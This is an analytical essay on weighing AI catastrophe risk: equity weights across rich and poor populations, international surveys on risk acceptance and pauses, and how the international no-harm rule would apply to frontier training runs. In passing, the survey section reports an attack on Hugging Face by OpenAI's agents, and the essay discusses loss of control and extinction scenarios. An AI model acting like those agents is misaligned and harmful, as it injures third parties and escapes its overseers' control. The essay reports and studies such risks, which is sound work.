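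The IPCC's published text acknowledged that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives". The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* also explained why the two sides disagreed about the effect of valuing lives equally. Valuing every life at the world average could leave total damage unchanged and raise poor countries' share of it, as David Pearce had said. Valuing every life at the rich countries' level, which the objecting governments preferred, would multiply the total several times.

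In 2001 the IPCC decided in favor of a uniform average, according to IPCC (2007). *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report, cites an estimate of about €1 million per life and acknowledges that this is not what individuals would pay.

### Equity weights

An *equity weight* is a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when a poorer person gains or loses it:

weight = (reference consumption ÷ own consumption)^η

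Eta (η) works like gamma, but it compares different people instead of different outcomes for one person. If the reference is the average American and η is 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much has a weight of 10. If η is 2, the weight is 100. If η is 0, everyone has a weight of 1, which gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Azar and Sterner made an early case for this approach in *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (1996, republished as a book chapter in 2017). They objected that economists added up gains and losses as if money were equally useful to everyone. In their main example, well-being rises with the logarithm of income (an η of 1), so losing 1.5% of income hurts a rich person and a poor person equally, although the rich person loses many more dollars.

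Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009), in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that weighting substantially raises estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. The estimates also varied by a factor of about 100 depending on which region's income served as the reference. The reference works like a unit of measurement, and Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) point out that it cannot affect a decision as long as all costs and benefits have the same one. A carbon cost calculated with American income as the reference can be compared with what Americans pay to cut emissions, but not with what Indians pay.

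Prest and colleagues calculated how weighting changes the *social cost of carbon*, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. With American income as the reference, weighting multiplies the cost by nearly 8 if η is 1.4 and by more than 25 if η is 2. Most of the damage occurs outside the United States, and more than 90% of the world's people have less than the median American income, so nearly every weight is above 1.

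### Negishi weights

Many climate models use *Negishi weights*, which work in the opposite direction by counting a person's well-being for more the richer that person is. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes the method as multiplying a policy's effect on each person's well-being by that person's wealth before adding up. When η is 1, this exactly cancels the equity weight. An extra dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, and the Negishi weight then divides that good by ten. The total is the same as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, at least for small changes. Adding up plain dollars is therefore equivalent to valuing the well-being of the rich more highly.

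Stanton (2010) explains in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that modellers use Negishi weights because, without them, a model that maximises the world's well-being would recommend equalising incomes between regions. The weights hold the existing distribution of income fixed, so the model deals only with the climate. Stanton objects that this is an ethical assumption and that most people who use the models have never heard of it.

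The climate may not be separable from inequality in this way. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) shows that different welfare weights correspond to different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution. Someone setting weights for AI would face a similar choice. Weights that preserve the present distribution fit the view that a country developing AI may go ahead unless others pay it to stop, while other weights fit the view that it must compensate those it endangers.

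### An example with two blocs

Suppose the world has 1 billion rich people with a VSL of $10 million and 7 billion poor people with a VSL of $1 million. The rich have ten times the income of the poor, η is 1, and the rich bloc receives 90% of the gain from AI, G. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost the rich bloc $10,000 trillion and the poor bloc $7,000 trillion.

Gains and losses in the table are in thousands of trillions of dollars. The cutoff odds are the highest acceptable value of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. The last column gives the corresponding probability for a gain of $1,000 trillion.

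| Decision-maker | Gain counted | Loss counted | Cutoff odds | Cutoff if G is $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich bloc | 0.9G | 10 | G/11 | 8.3% |
| Planner without weights | G | 17 | G/17 | 5.6% |
| Planner with equity weights | 1.9G | 80 | G/42 | 2.3% |
| Poor bloc | 0.1G | 7 | G/70 | 1.4% |

The weighted planner multiplies the poor bloc's gains and losses by 10. The bloc's gain rises from 0.1G to G and its loss from 7 to 70, so the total gain is 1.9G and the total loss is 80. A planner with Negishi weights would get G/17, the same as the planner without weights.

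Prest and colleagues describe three ways the US government could treat foreigners in climate policy. It could ignore them, count their dollars at face value, or weight their dollars by income. These options match the first three rows.

The weighted planner's cutoff odds are the average of the two blocs' own cutoff odds, weighted by population. The unweighted planner instead weights each bloc by the money it has at stake. This gives the rich bloc 59% of the influence, although it has an eighth of the people.

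If gains were proportional to income, the rich bloc would receive 59% of them, and all four cutoffs would be G/17. Both blocs would accept the same risk, so weighting would change nothing. A medical advance that added the same number of years to every life would distribute gains this way, because the value people put on those years is proportional to income in the example. If AI instead gave everyone in the world the same amount of cash, the weighted planner would accept more risk than the unweighted one, with cutoff odds of about G/9. Equity weights therefore lower the acceptable risk only when the poor get less than their income share of the gains.

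### Why gains need weights too

A planner who weighted the losses but left the gains in plain dollars would get G/80, about half the correct cutoff. This would exaggerate the case against AI, because it would value a poor person's life the same as a rich person's but value a poor person's extra income at a tenth of what it should be.

Valuing all lives at the world average doesn't solve the problem. The average VSL in the example is about $2.1 million, so the total loss is still $17,000 trillion and the cutoff returns to G/17. Two methods that count every life equally therefore give cutoffs that differ almost fivefold, as in the IPCC dispute. If the planner also weights the gains, the cutoff is G/42 whichever reference income is used.

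The same mismatch explains the most alarming of the earlier comparisons, between a selfish American cutoff of 4.9% and a planner's cutoff of only 1.0% or 0.4%. The planner's figures measure losses in lives but gains in dollars. Weighting both sides with an η of 1, and treating the rest of the world as one bloc with equal incomes, raises the planner's cutoff to 6.4% or 1.8%. The American cutoff is then at most about three times the planner's, down from twelve times. The true gap could be larger because the rest of the world includes both Germany and Malawi, and much of its gain would go to the richer countries.

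Weights have a much larger effect on safety spending, provided that the rich pay for it. In the exponential model, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the loss that the decision-maker counts. The unweighted planner therefore leaves 10/17 (59%) as much risk as the rich bloc would, and the weighted planner leaves 10/80 (an eighth). The gains hardly affect how much to spend on safety, so they can't offset the extra weight on poor people's losses. Equity weights are thus mainly a reason to make AI safer, and only sometimes a reason not to build it.

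### Government practice

Germany has used equity weights the longest. Its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended them since its first handbook on environmental costs in 2007, according to the agency's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. The agency takes German income as the reference, so it values climate damage as if all of it happened in Germany.

The current edition of *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at €990 if the well-being of future generations counts as much as that of people alive now, and at €345 if future well-being is discounted at 1% a year. Both figures include equity weights. Its guidance for users outside Germany is to adjust the costs to local incomes, which amounts to changing the reference.

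Britain used an equity-weighted carbon cost in the early 2000s but later switched to a price based on the cost of meeting its emissions targets. According to Prest and colleagues, British rules still allow equity weights in cost-benefit analysis.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget first allowed federal agencies to weight costs and benefits by income in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. The circular suggested an η of 1.4, which gives people with half the median American income about 2.6 times the weight of people with the median income. Agencies did not have to use weights, but any agency that did had to apply them to all costs and benefits, so it could not make the mistake of weighting only losses. The circular gave no specific guidance on weighting foreigners. Prest and colleagues extended its formula to them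 and estimated the cost of carbon at $400 to more than $1,300 a tonne, depending on the weight given to the future. The Environmental Protection Agency's official figure was $190.

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the new circular withdrawn and the 2003 version, which has no such weights, reinstated. The weights had been available for less than 15 months. Germany's weights have lasted much longer, but they are an environment agency's recommendations, and regulation depends far more on cost-benefit analysis in the United States than in Germany.

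### Objections to equity weights

Nobody knows the right value of η. Prest and colleagues give 1 to 2 as the usual range, and their carbon cost varies enormously within it. The choice matters less in the two-bloc example, because the weights apply to both gains and losses. The cutoff odds are G/42 for an η of 1, G/54 for 1.4 and G/65 for 2, and they can never fall below the poor bloc's own G/70. Leaving out the weights is also a choice, because it sets η to zero and so implies that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

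It is also unclear whether η should equal gamma. Economists often estimate gamma from how people treat risks to their own income, and someone can be cautious with their savings yet care little about inequality. But a government that used a gamma of 2 to justify its own caution and an η of 0 for foreigners would have to explain why an extra dollar matters less to its citizens as they get richer but matters equally to rich and poor countries.

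A high η can value lives oddly. With an η of 1.4, a poor person's death in the example would count for $25 million, two and a half times as much as a rich person's. Equity weights treat all lives equally only if η equals the income elasticity of VSL, and both are 1 in the example. If the elasticity were 1.5 and η stayed at 1, a poor person's death would count for about a third as much as a rich person's. A planner who wants to treat lives equally could instead give every life the same value and use equity weights only for money.

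Averages also hide inequality within countries. The German agency, for example, ignores income differences among Germans. According to Anthoff and colleagues, estimates of carbon damage can more than double when researchers use country data instead of regional data. With AI, the gains in a poor country might go mostly to a small elite. If the poor bloc's 10% of the gain went entirely to people with rich-country incomes, its weight would be 1 instead of 10, and the weighted planner's cutoff odds would drop from G/42 to G/80. This is a good reason to use finer data but hardly a reason to drop the weights, since counting plain dollars leaves out inequality both within and between countries.

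Many economists would rather choose the policy with the largest total gain and deal with inequality through transfers. In the example, if the rich bloc handed over 31% of G, gains would be proportional to income and everyone would accept the same risk. But that transfer would be hard to secure. The IPCC's 1995 summary accepts separating efficiency from fairness only if institutions exist, or can be created, to carry out the redistribution. Rich countries now give well under 1% of their income in foreign aid, and no institution could make an AI developer's government hand over 31% of the gains. The promise would also have to be binding before the AI was switched on, because people killed in a catastrophe could not be compensated afterwards.

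One objection to weighting is that it overrides poor people's own choices about how much to pay for safety. A Malawian who would pay only $18 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death presumably has better uses for any more money, and a planner would do harm by making Malawi spend as much per person as Americans would. The objection is sound against using rich-country values when poor people pay the bill. It doesn't apply to the two-bloc example, because multiplying the poor bloc's gains and losses by the same number leaves its own cutoff at G/70. The weights only change how much that cutoff counts relative to the rich bloc's.

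Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, raise a related concern for national governments, that earlier weighting methods did not value damage at home at domestic prices. A government can largely avoid this problem by using its own country's average income as the reference, as Germany does. It then counts a dollar for its average citizen as one dollar and a dollar for a poorer foreigner as more than one. Some voters will dislike that, but they would be objecting to counting foreigners' well-being equally, not to the arithmetic.

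### Weights for an AI catastrophe

Equity-weighted estimates for an AI catastrophe seem rare or nonexistent. The models by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner each use a single representative person, so they cannot weight gains and losses differently for rich and poor people.

The carbon method would also need to change for use with AI. A fixed weight is accurate only for small gains and losses, and AI might make people several times richer. If η is 1, doubling a person's income is worth about 69% of what a fixed weight implies, and multiplying it by ten is worth about 26%. Fixed weights would therefore overstate the gains and make the cutoff too high. A better method would calculate each group's well-being with and without AI, as Jones does for the average American, and add up the results.

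That calculation would require:

- the gains from AI in each country and income group, including profits, cheap services and better health
- consumption in each group, adjusted for local prices
- the value of a statistical life in poor countries, or a decision to value all lives equally
- the likely deaths in each country from pandemics, wars and other disasters short of extinction
- the cost of safety measures and who would pay for them

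Local prices make a large difference. With an η of 1, using market exchange rates instead would make India's weight nearly four times larger.

The most important gap is probably the distribution of the gains. In the two-bloc example, raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the weighted planner's cutoff odds by about a third, while raising the rich bloc's share of the gains from 59% to 90% lowers them by about 60%. Researchers could start with who owns the AI companies and who pays for their products, because they can study these now but can only guess how many people a catastrophe would kill in each country.

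## What surveys show about risk acceptance in different countries

Income alone could not show whether people in poorer outside countries would accept more or less risk than Americans. Surveys might, but pollsters have hardly ever asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. They have asked people in more than 140 countries how they feel about AI, and in about 50 whether it needs regulation. The same person can be excited about AI, want strict rules for it and refuse even a 0.1% chance of extinction. So even if Indians feel happier about AI than Americans do, they may not accept more risk.

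### How people feel about AI

In September 2026, Gallup and the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published surveys of 37 countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of its countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. These findings are compatible, since someone may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to put people out of work. Gallup's respondents were also more hopeful about themselves than about their countries. In 25 countries, most adults who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

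Pew's previous survey, in spring 2025, covered 25 countries, not including China. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited, and 42% felt both equally. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where half of adults were mainly concerned, and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%). In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 Americans the same question, and 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited (SSRS, 2026).

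The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both, and many do. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, the two emotions were about equally common. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* describes people in Asia and Latin America as more positive on average. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain said AI products made them nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited. Stanford HAI, reporting on Ipsos' 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, finds especially strong optimism in China and Southeast Asia.

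The largest surveys are older, and their results vary widely by region. For the 2019 World Risk Poll, Gallup asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The share expecting harm was 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47% in North America, 43% in Europe, 11% in East Asia and 9% in China, according to The Next Web. The 2021 poll repeated the question with 125,000 people in 121 countries. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funds the poll, reports that 39% expected mostly help and 28% mostly harm. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected mostly harm, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia, and the foundation found that people and countries with lower incomes were the most wary.

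This finding contradicts the common claim that poorer countries are more optimistic about AI. Opinions may have changed since 2021, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and few respondents had used anything like it. The difference could also come from who answered, since Gallup's interviewers also reach people without internet access, while Ipsos surveys people online.

### Support for rules and a pause

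Most people want some regulation of AI, whatever they feel about it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times reports that 83% expected a wide range of benefits, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation necessary. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries supported an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. In Pew's survey, Italians were three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI, yet support for a regulator was about the same in both countries.

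The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that consults the public about AI, runs a series of surveys called Global Dialogues. Its report *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders mainly responsible. The organization says each round has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. That is about 14 people per country, which would give a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points for each country. The surveys can therefore suggest what people around the world think, but the national samples are too small to show how countries such as Kenya and Japan differ.

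Pollsters have asked about pausing AI development mainly in rich countries. From 13 to 15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue for the sake of large benefits. These figures come from a Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). A Romanian report, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, says support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

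The wording probably affected these answers, because it combined a pause with the opinion that today's AI is good enough, and people may hold one view without the other. In late 2025, Ipsos asked people in 21 countries, including all six in Politico's survey, to choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. Ipsos (2026) reports that 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. Google, which sells AI, commissioned the Ipsos survey. Neither question specified how long a pause would last or whether rivals would pause too.

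Politico's poll also found that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others in AI for the sake of a safer approach, Digi24 reports. Nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. But even in this group, slightly more wanted a pause (44%) than wanted to continue (40%).

It is hard to tell how much the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But concern was already high. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported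 in June, just over a third ranked AI among their top worries for the next five years, more than named immigration or energy security (GZERO Media, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Politico's poll and AP-NORC's both followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but neither covered a poor country. Measuring a change in opinion would require asking the same question before and after the incidents.

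### Why people in some emerging economies sound more optimistic

Pew Research Center found more concern about AI in richer countries on average, but there were exceptions. South Korea is rich and had the lowest concern in Pew's 2025 survey. Brazil is much poorer, but it was among the most worried countries, along with the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece.

*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, from Ipsos, reports that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook. People whose incomes have grown quickly may expect new technology to make them even richer. This explanation fits China and much of Southeast Asia well. The Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that East Asians are also optimistic because China, Japan and South Korea are leaders in developing AI. That doesn't explain why Americans are among the least optimistic people in the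 world, since the United States leads in AI development too.

Age probably explains only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that adults under 35 in every country are 20 percentage points less likely than older adults to be mainly concerned, and that they make up half of adults in India and a quarter in the United States. India's younger population would then account for 5 points of the 31-point gap between the two countries.

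Trust in government could matter more. Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that a median of 55% in Pew's 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans had little confidence in either main party to manage it. But people who trust their government may think a catastrophe is unlikely without being willing to accept a higher chance of one, and they might become much less optimistic after an accident.

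Using AI could make people more or less worried about it. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, against 15.4% in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Pew finds more worry in rich countries than in poor ones, which suggests that using AI does not reassure people. Perhaps people in rich countries worry more because more of them do office work that AI can also do. India is a problem for this explanation, since so much of its foreign income comes from software and call centres.

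Lack of awareness may also make countries look more relaxed about AI than they are. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 14% of adults across countries had heard nothing about AI, and people in poorer countries had heard less than people in richer ones. People who have never heard of AI are unlikely to say they are mainly concerned about it. If 40% of a country's adults had heard nothing and a third of the rest were mainly concerned, the published figure would be only 20%. That would look like optimism, even though those who had heard of AI would be about as worried as people in the median country.

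Online surveys have a related problem in countries where many people are offline. For Google's survey, Ipsos recruited Indian and Nigerian respondents from online panels and by "river sampling", which means inviting people who happen to be visiting websites. In the United States, it used a panel recruited from randomly chosen home addresses (Ipsos 2026). The Indian and Nigerian respondents were therefore probably richer, better educated and more urban than the general population, while the Americans were fairly typical. The World Risk Poll found that poorer people were more wary, so leaving them out should make a country look more optimistic than it is.

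In some countries, people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, or to avoid giving negative answers. This could inflate excitement in Ipsos's results, although it should inflate nervousness too. It can't easily explain India's 19% in Pew's survey, because Pew offered a choice of three answers instead of a statement to agree with. In China, some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

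A hopeful economic outlook seems the most likely explanation for the survey results in East Asia, since Gallup found optimism there before ChatGPT came out and in samples that included people offline. For the poorest countries, low awareness and unrepresentative samples are at least as plausible as real optimism.

### Acceptance of a stated chance of catastrophe

Politico's poll asked people how likely they thought AI was to destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% in each country considered the risk at least moderate, and an average of 12% said humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. These answers show how large people think the risk is, but people who agree on that can disagree about whether to accept it. In every country, more people saw at least a moderate risk than wanted a pause, so some people who saw that risk did not choose a pause.

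Even people's stated beliefs about AI risk depend on how the question is asked. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9% to 16% picked AI, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. Someone who ranks AI fourth would not have picked it, but might still tell Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate.

An Australian survey comes closest to asking what risk people would accept. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that University of Queensland researchers surveyed 933 Australians in 2025 and found that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher.

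Spread over the world's population, 150 deaths a year is the same average risk as a yearly extinction chance of about 1 in 55 million. In Jones's model, Americans would accept a yearly chance nearly a million times higher, 1.7%, in return for 10% growth. Much of the difference probably comes from the survey question. The Australians were choosing a standard, and a high standard seems to have no downside if people aren't told what they would give up for it. Jones derives his figure from what people pay to avoid small everyday risks. Neither method has people weigh a chance of catastrophe against a benefit.

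Choice experiments measure how much of one thing people would give up for another. Researchers ask people to choose between two or more options, vary details such as the price or the risk at random, and infer the trade-off from the choices. The 11-country survey from 2024 used a similar method to study jobs. It gave respondents different scenarios in which companies brought AI into the workplace, and asked how strictly governments should regulate it. Demand for strict rules was highest when workers lost their jobs and the companies made no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People in rich countries therefore seem to accept more disruption if workers gain something from it, but none of the scenarios included a risk of mass death.

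No known study compares the probability of an AI catastrophe that people in different countries would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology asked national security professionals about tolerable risk in a survey, but people who have spent their careers in one field don't represent the public of any country.

### Whether people outside the developer countries want less risk

| | Feelings about AI | Pace and pauses | Acceptance of a stated risk |
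|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% mainly concerned, 9% mainly excited (2026) | 64% say AI is developing too fast, and about half would pause (2026) | No comparable figure |
| China | 9% expected mostly harm (2019) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Rich outside countries | From 16% mainly concerned in South Korea to 50% in Italy (2025) | 45% to 51% would pause in five Western countries (2026) | 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as flying (2025) |
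| Lower-income countries | 19% mainly concerned in India (2025), 51% expected mostly harm in Eastern Africa (2021) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

Surveys give fairly good evidence that the public in rich Western countries is cautious. The evidence is equally good for the United States, so it doesn't show that outside countries want less risk than a developer country does. In the theory, Americans should accept more risk because they would receive a larger share of the gains. But most Americans may not expect much of that share, since the profits go to owners and many people fear for their jobs. The American public may disagree more with the government and companies that decide on its behalf than with the public in other countries.

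Chinese people seem much less worried than Europeans, so China might fit the theory better. But the clearest figure is seven years old and concerns harm in general. It is weak evidence of what chance of extinction Chinese people would accept, or whether they would accept a higher chance than people in India.

The claim that most people outside the developer countries want less risk remains unproven. The five outside countries in Politico's poll have about 310 million people, or 5% of the population outside the United States and China. Pollsters have not asked most of the other 95% a comparable question about a pause, and what is known about their feelings is contradictory. The evidence also does not show that they would accept the risk, and a developer government could not fairly treat excitement about chatbots in Lagos or Jakarta as consent to a chance of extinction.

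### A survey that would settle it

A better survey would be a choice experiment that told people the probability of catastrophe instead of asking them to guess it. Each person would choose between going ahead with a powerful AI system and waiting. The survey would state the gain to their household, any extra years of healthy life and the chance that everyone dies, and would vary these numbers at random. For example, if 55% of a country's people would go ahead at a 1% risk but only 30% at 5%, the highest risk the median person would accept is between the two, at roughly 2%.

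The size of the gain needs care because people in outside countries might refuse either because they are more cautious by nature or because they expect to receive less. The researchers could separate these reasons by running two versions of the survey. One would offer everyone the same percentage rise in income, and the other would use forecast gains, such as those from the IMF model. The first would test the prediction that poorer people accept more risk for the same growth, and the second would show what people think of the deal they are likely to get.

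A simple question would need about 2,000 people per country, for a margin of error of around 2 points. If researchers split them into ten groups and showed each a different gain and risk, the margin for one group would be about 7 points, so each person should make several choices. The survey would need to include the United States and China, some rich countries outside those two, and the largest poorer countries. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh have about 40% of the people outside the United States and China. Interviewers should visit people at home in places where many are offline, and researchers should report "don't know" separately instead of counting it as a lack of concern.

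The questions would be difficult to write. Many people do not distinguish well between 0.01% and 1%, so interviewers could show each risk as black dots among 10,000 white ones and check that respondents understood it. Some people will refuse to believe that a computer program could kill everyone. The survey could describe the cause only as "a new technology" to half the sample, to see whether the word "AI" changes the answers. In China, officials might not allow the question, and respondents might not answer freely.

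Gallup already has most of the network needed to survey risk acceptance across countries. Its 2026 World Poll covers awareness of AI, use of it and attitudes toward it in more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain how hard it is to write questions that make sense both where AI is familiar and where few people have used it. The results should show whether people in poorer countries really are more optimistic about AI, but they can't show what chance of catastrophe people would accept unless the questions state a risk and a benefit.

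The claim that most people, who live in countries not developing AI, want less risk would hold if their median cutoff for acceptable risk was lower than the American and Chinese medians when each country was offered its forecast gain. If the gap disappeared when everyone was offered the same gain, sharing the benefits of AI more evenly could remove much of the disagreement. If the gap remained, people in countries not developing AI would want less risk even with an equal share.

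## What international law offers countries exposed to another state's AI risk

Surveys do not yet show how much AI risk people in outside countries would accept, but their governments may have a legal right to some protection regardless. The *no-harm rule* in international law requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. It is part of *customary law*, the practices that states generally follow because they regard them as binding, so it applies even to countries that have not signed a treaty. The rule fits AI risk fairly well in principle, but enforcing it against the United States or China would be extremely hard.

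### How the no-harm rule developed

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. The two governments took the matter to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada had to make sure the damage stopped.

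The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, broadened the principle in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

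In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina objected to mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had breached a treaty between them by failing to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but not that it had polluted the river unlawfully. Argentina won a declaration of the treaty breach, and the mill already in operation stayed open.

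The fullest statement of the rule is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of the articles (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and by 2015 they had not led to a treaty (International Law Commission, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). The articles are therefore not binding in themselves, but courts cite them as evidence of what customary international law requires.

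### The rule applied to a frontier training run

Suppose an American company is about to train a model that well-informed experts think has a 1% chance (an illustrative figure) of causing human extinction. The US government either licenses the training run or does nothing.

The no-harm rule applies only if there is a risk of *significant harm*. The International Law Commission counts "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as such a risk, and it judges a risk by its probability and size together. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Even at 0.01%, which is higher than LeCun's estimate, the average is 800,000. Most published estimates would therefore meet the test. But the Commission set no minimum probability, so a government that considers the risk practically zero could deny that the rule applies.

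The danger must also be *foreseeable*. A state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have expected, but it is judged by what a properly informed observer would have known, and it must look for dangers as well as respond to known ones. Both developer countries would find it hard to claim they were unaware of AI's dangers. Heads of AI companies have publicly warned of extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable".

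The rule demands *due diligence*, which means that a state must take the care a good government would, and more where the danger is greater or the state is richer. It does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs. When a private company runs the activity, the state must regulate it and enforce its regulations. After a chemical spill from a Sandoz plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

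A developer country could reply that its laws give it no power to stop a training run. Britain tried a similar defence after the American Civil War, when the United States claimed damages for the *Alabama*, a warship that a private British shipyard had built for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that a state must change its laws if they are too weak to meet its international duties. The United States had argued for a stricter standard, in which the care required grows with the danger and the country's strength.

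A government that licensed an AI training run would need to attach safety conditions, inspect the work and be able to halt it. Doing nothing would leave it in a weaker position, because the International Law Commission's articles require the state's permission before any activity with a risk of this kind begins. American federal law does not require a licence for a training run. The US government could cite the company's own tests and voluntary promises, but a court would have to decide whether relying on them was reasonable for a danger this large.

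The state must also arrange an *impact assessment* before it gives permission. The ICJ treats this as a general duty wherever an activity may do significant harm across a border, but lets each state decide what the assessment must contain. Because there is no agreed method for estimating the chance of losing control of a model, a government could approve a thin report written by the company. But an assessment that considered only dangers to Americans would not meet this duty, because the purpose of the assessment is to examine harm abroad.

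The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* also provide for notification and consultation. A state that finds a significant risk must notify the countries in danger, send them the technical information and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. The two sides then seek a fair balance of interests, partly by weighing the activity's benefits to the state where it takes place against the potential harm to the other country. This is close to the comparison a global planner would make, but the other country has no veto. The state may also withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets, and an AI developer's government would probably claim both exceptions.

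The articles also call on governments to warn of an emergency without delay. Australia's only warning of the Medicare breach came late, and it came from the company. The United States could not reliably fulfil the duty to warn unless it first required its companies to report such incidents.

### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle. The version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 holds that states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues contend that this has become a general principle of international law, that it now extends beyond the environment, and that it requires states to act rather than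 only allowing them to. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from threats.

Exposed countries have some good legal authority for requiring action under uncertainty. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". In a case about industrial hazards in Romania, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the state had not seriously assessed the risks or informed the public. Druzin and colleagues recall the argument that small island states made about climate change in 1991, when the science was less certain: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This argument applies with more force to loss of control of AI, since the first conclusive proof could be the catastrophe itself.

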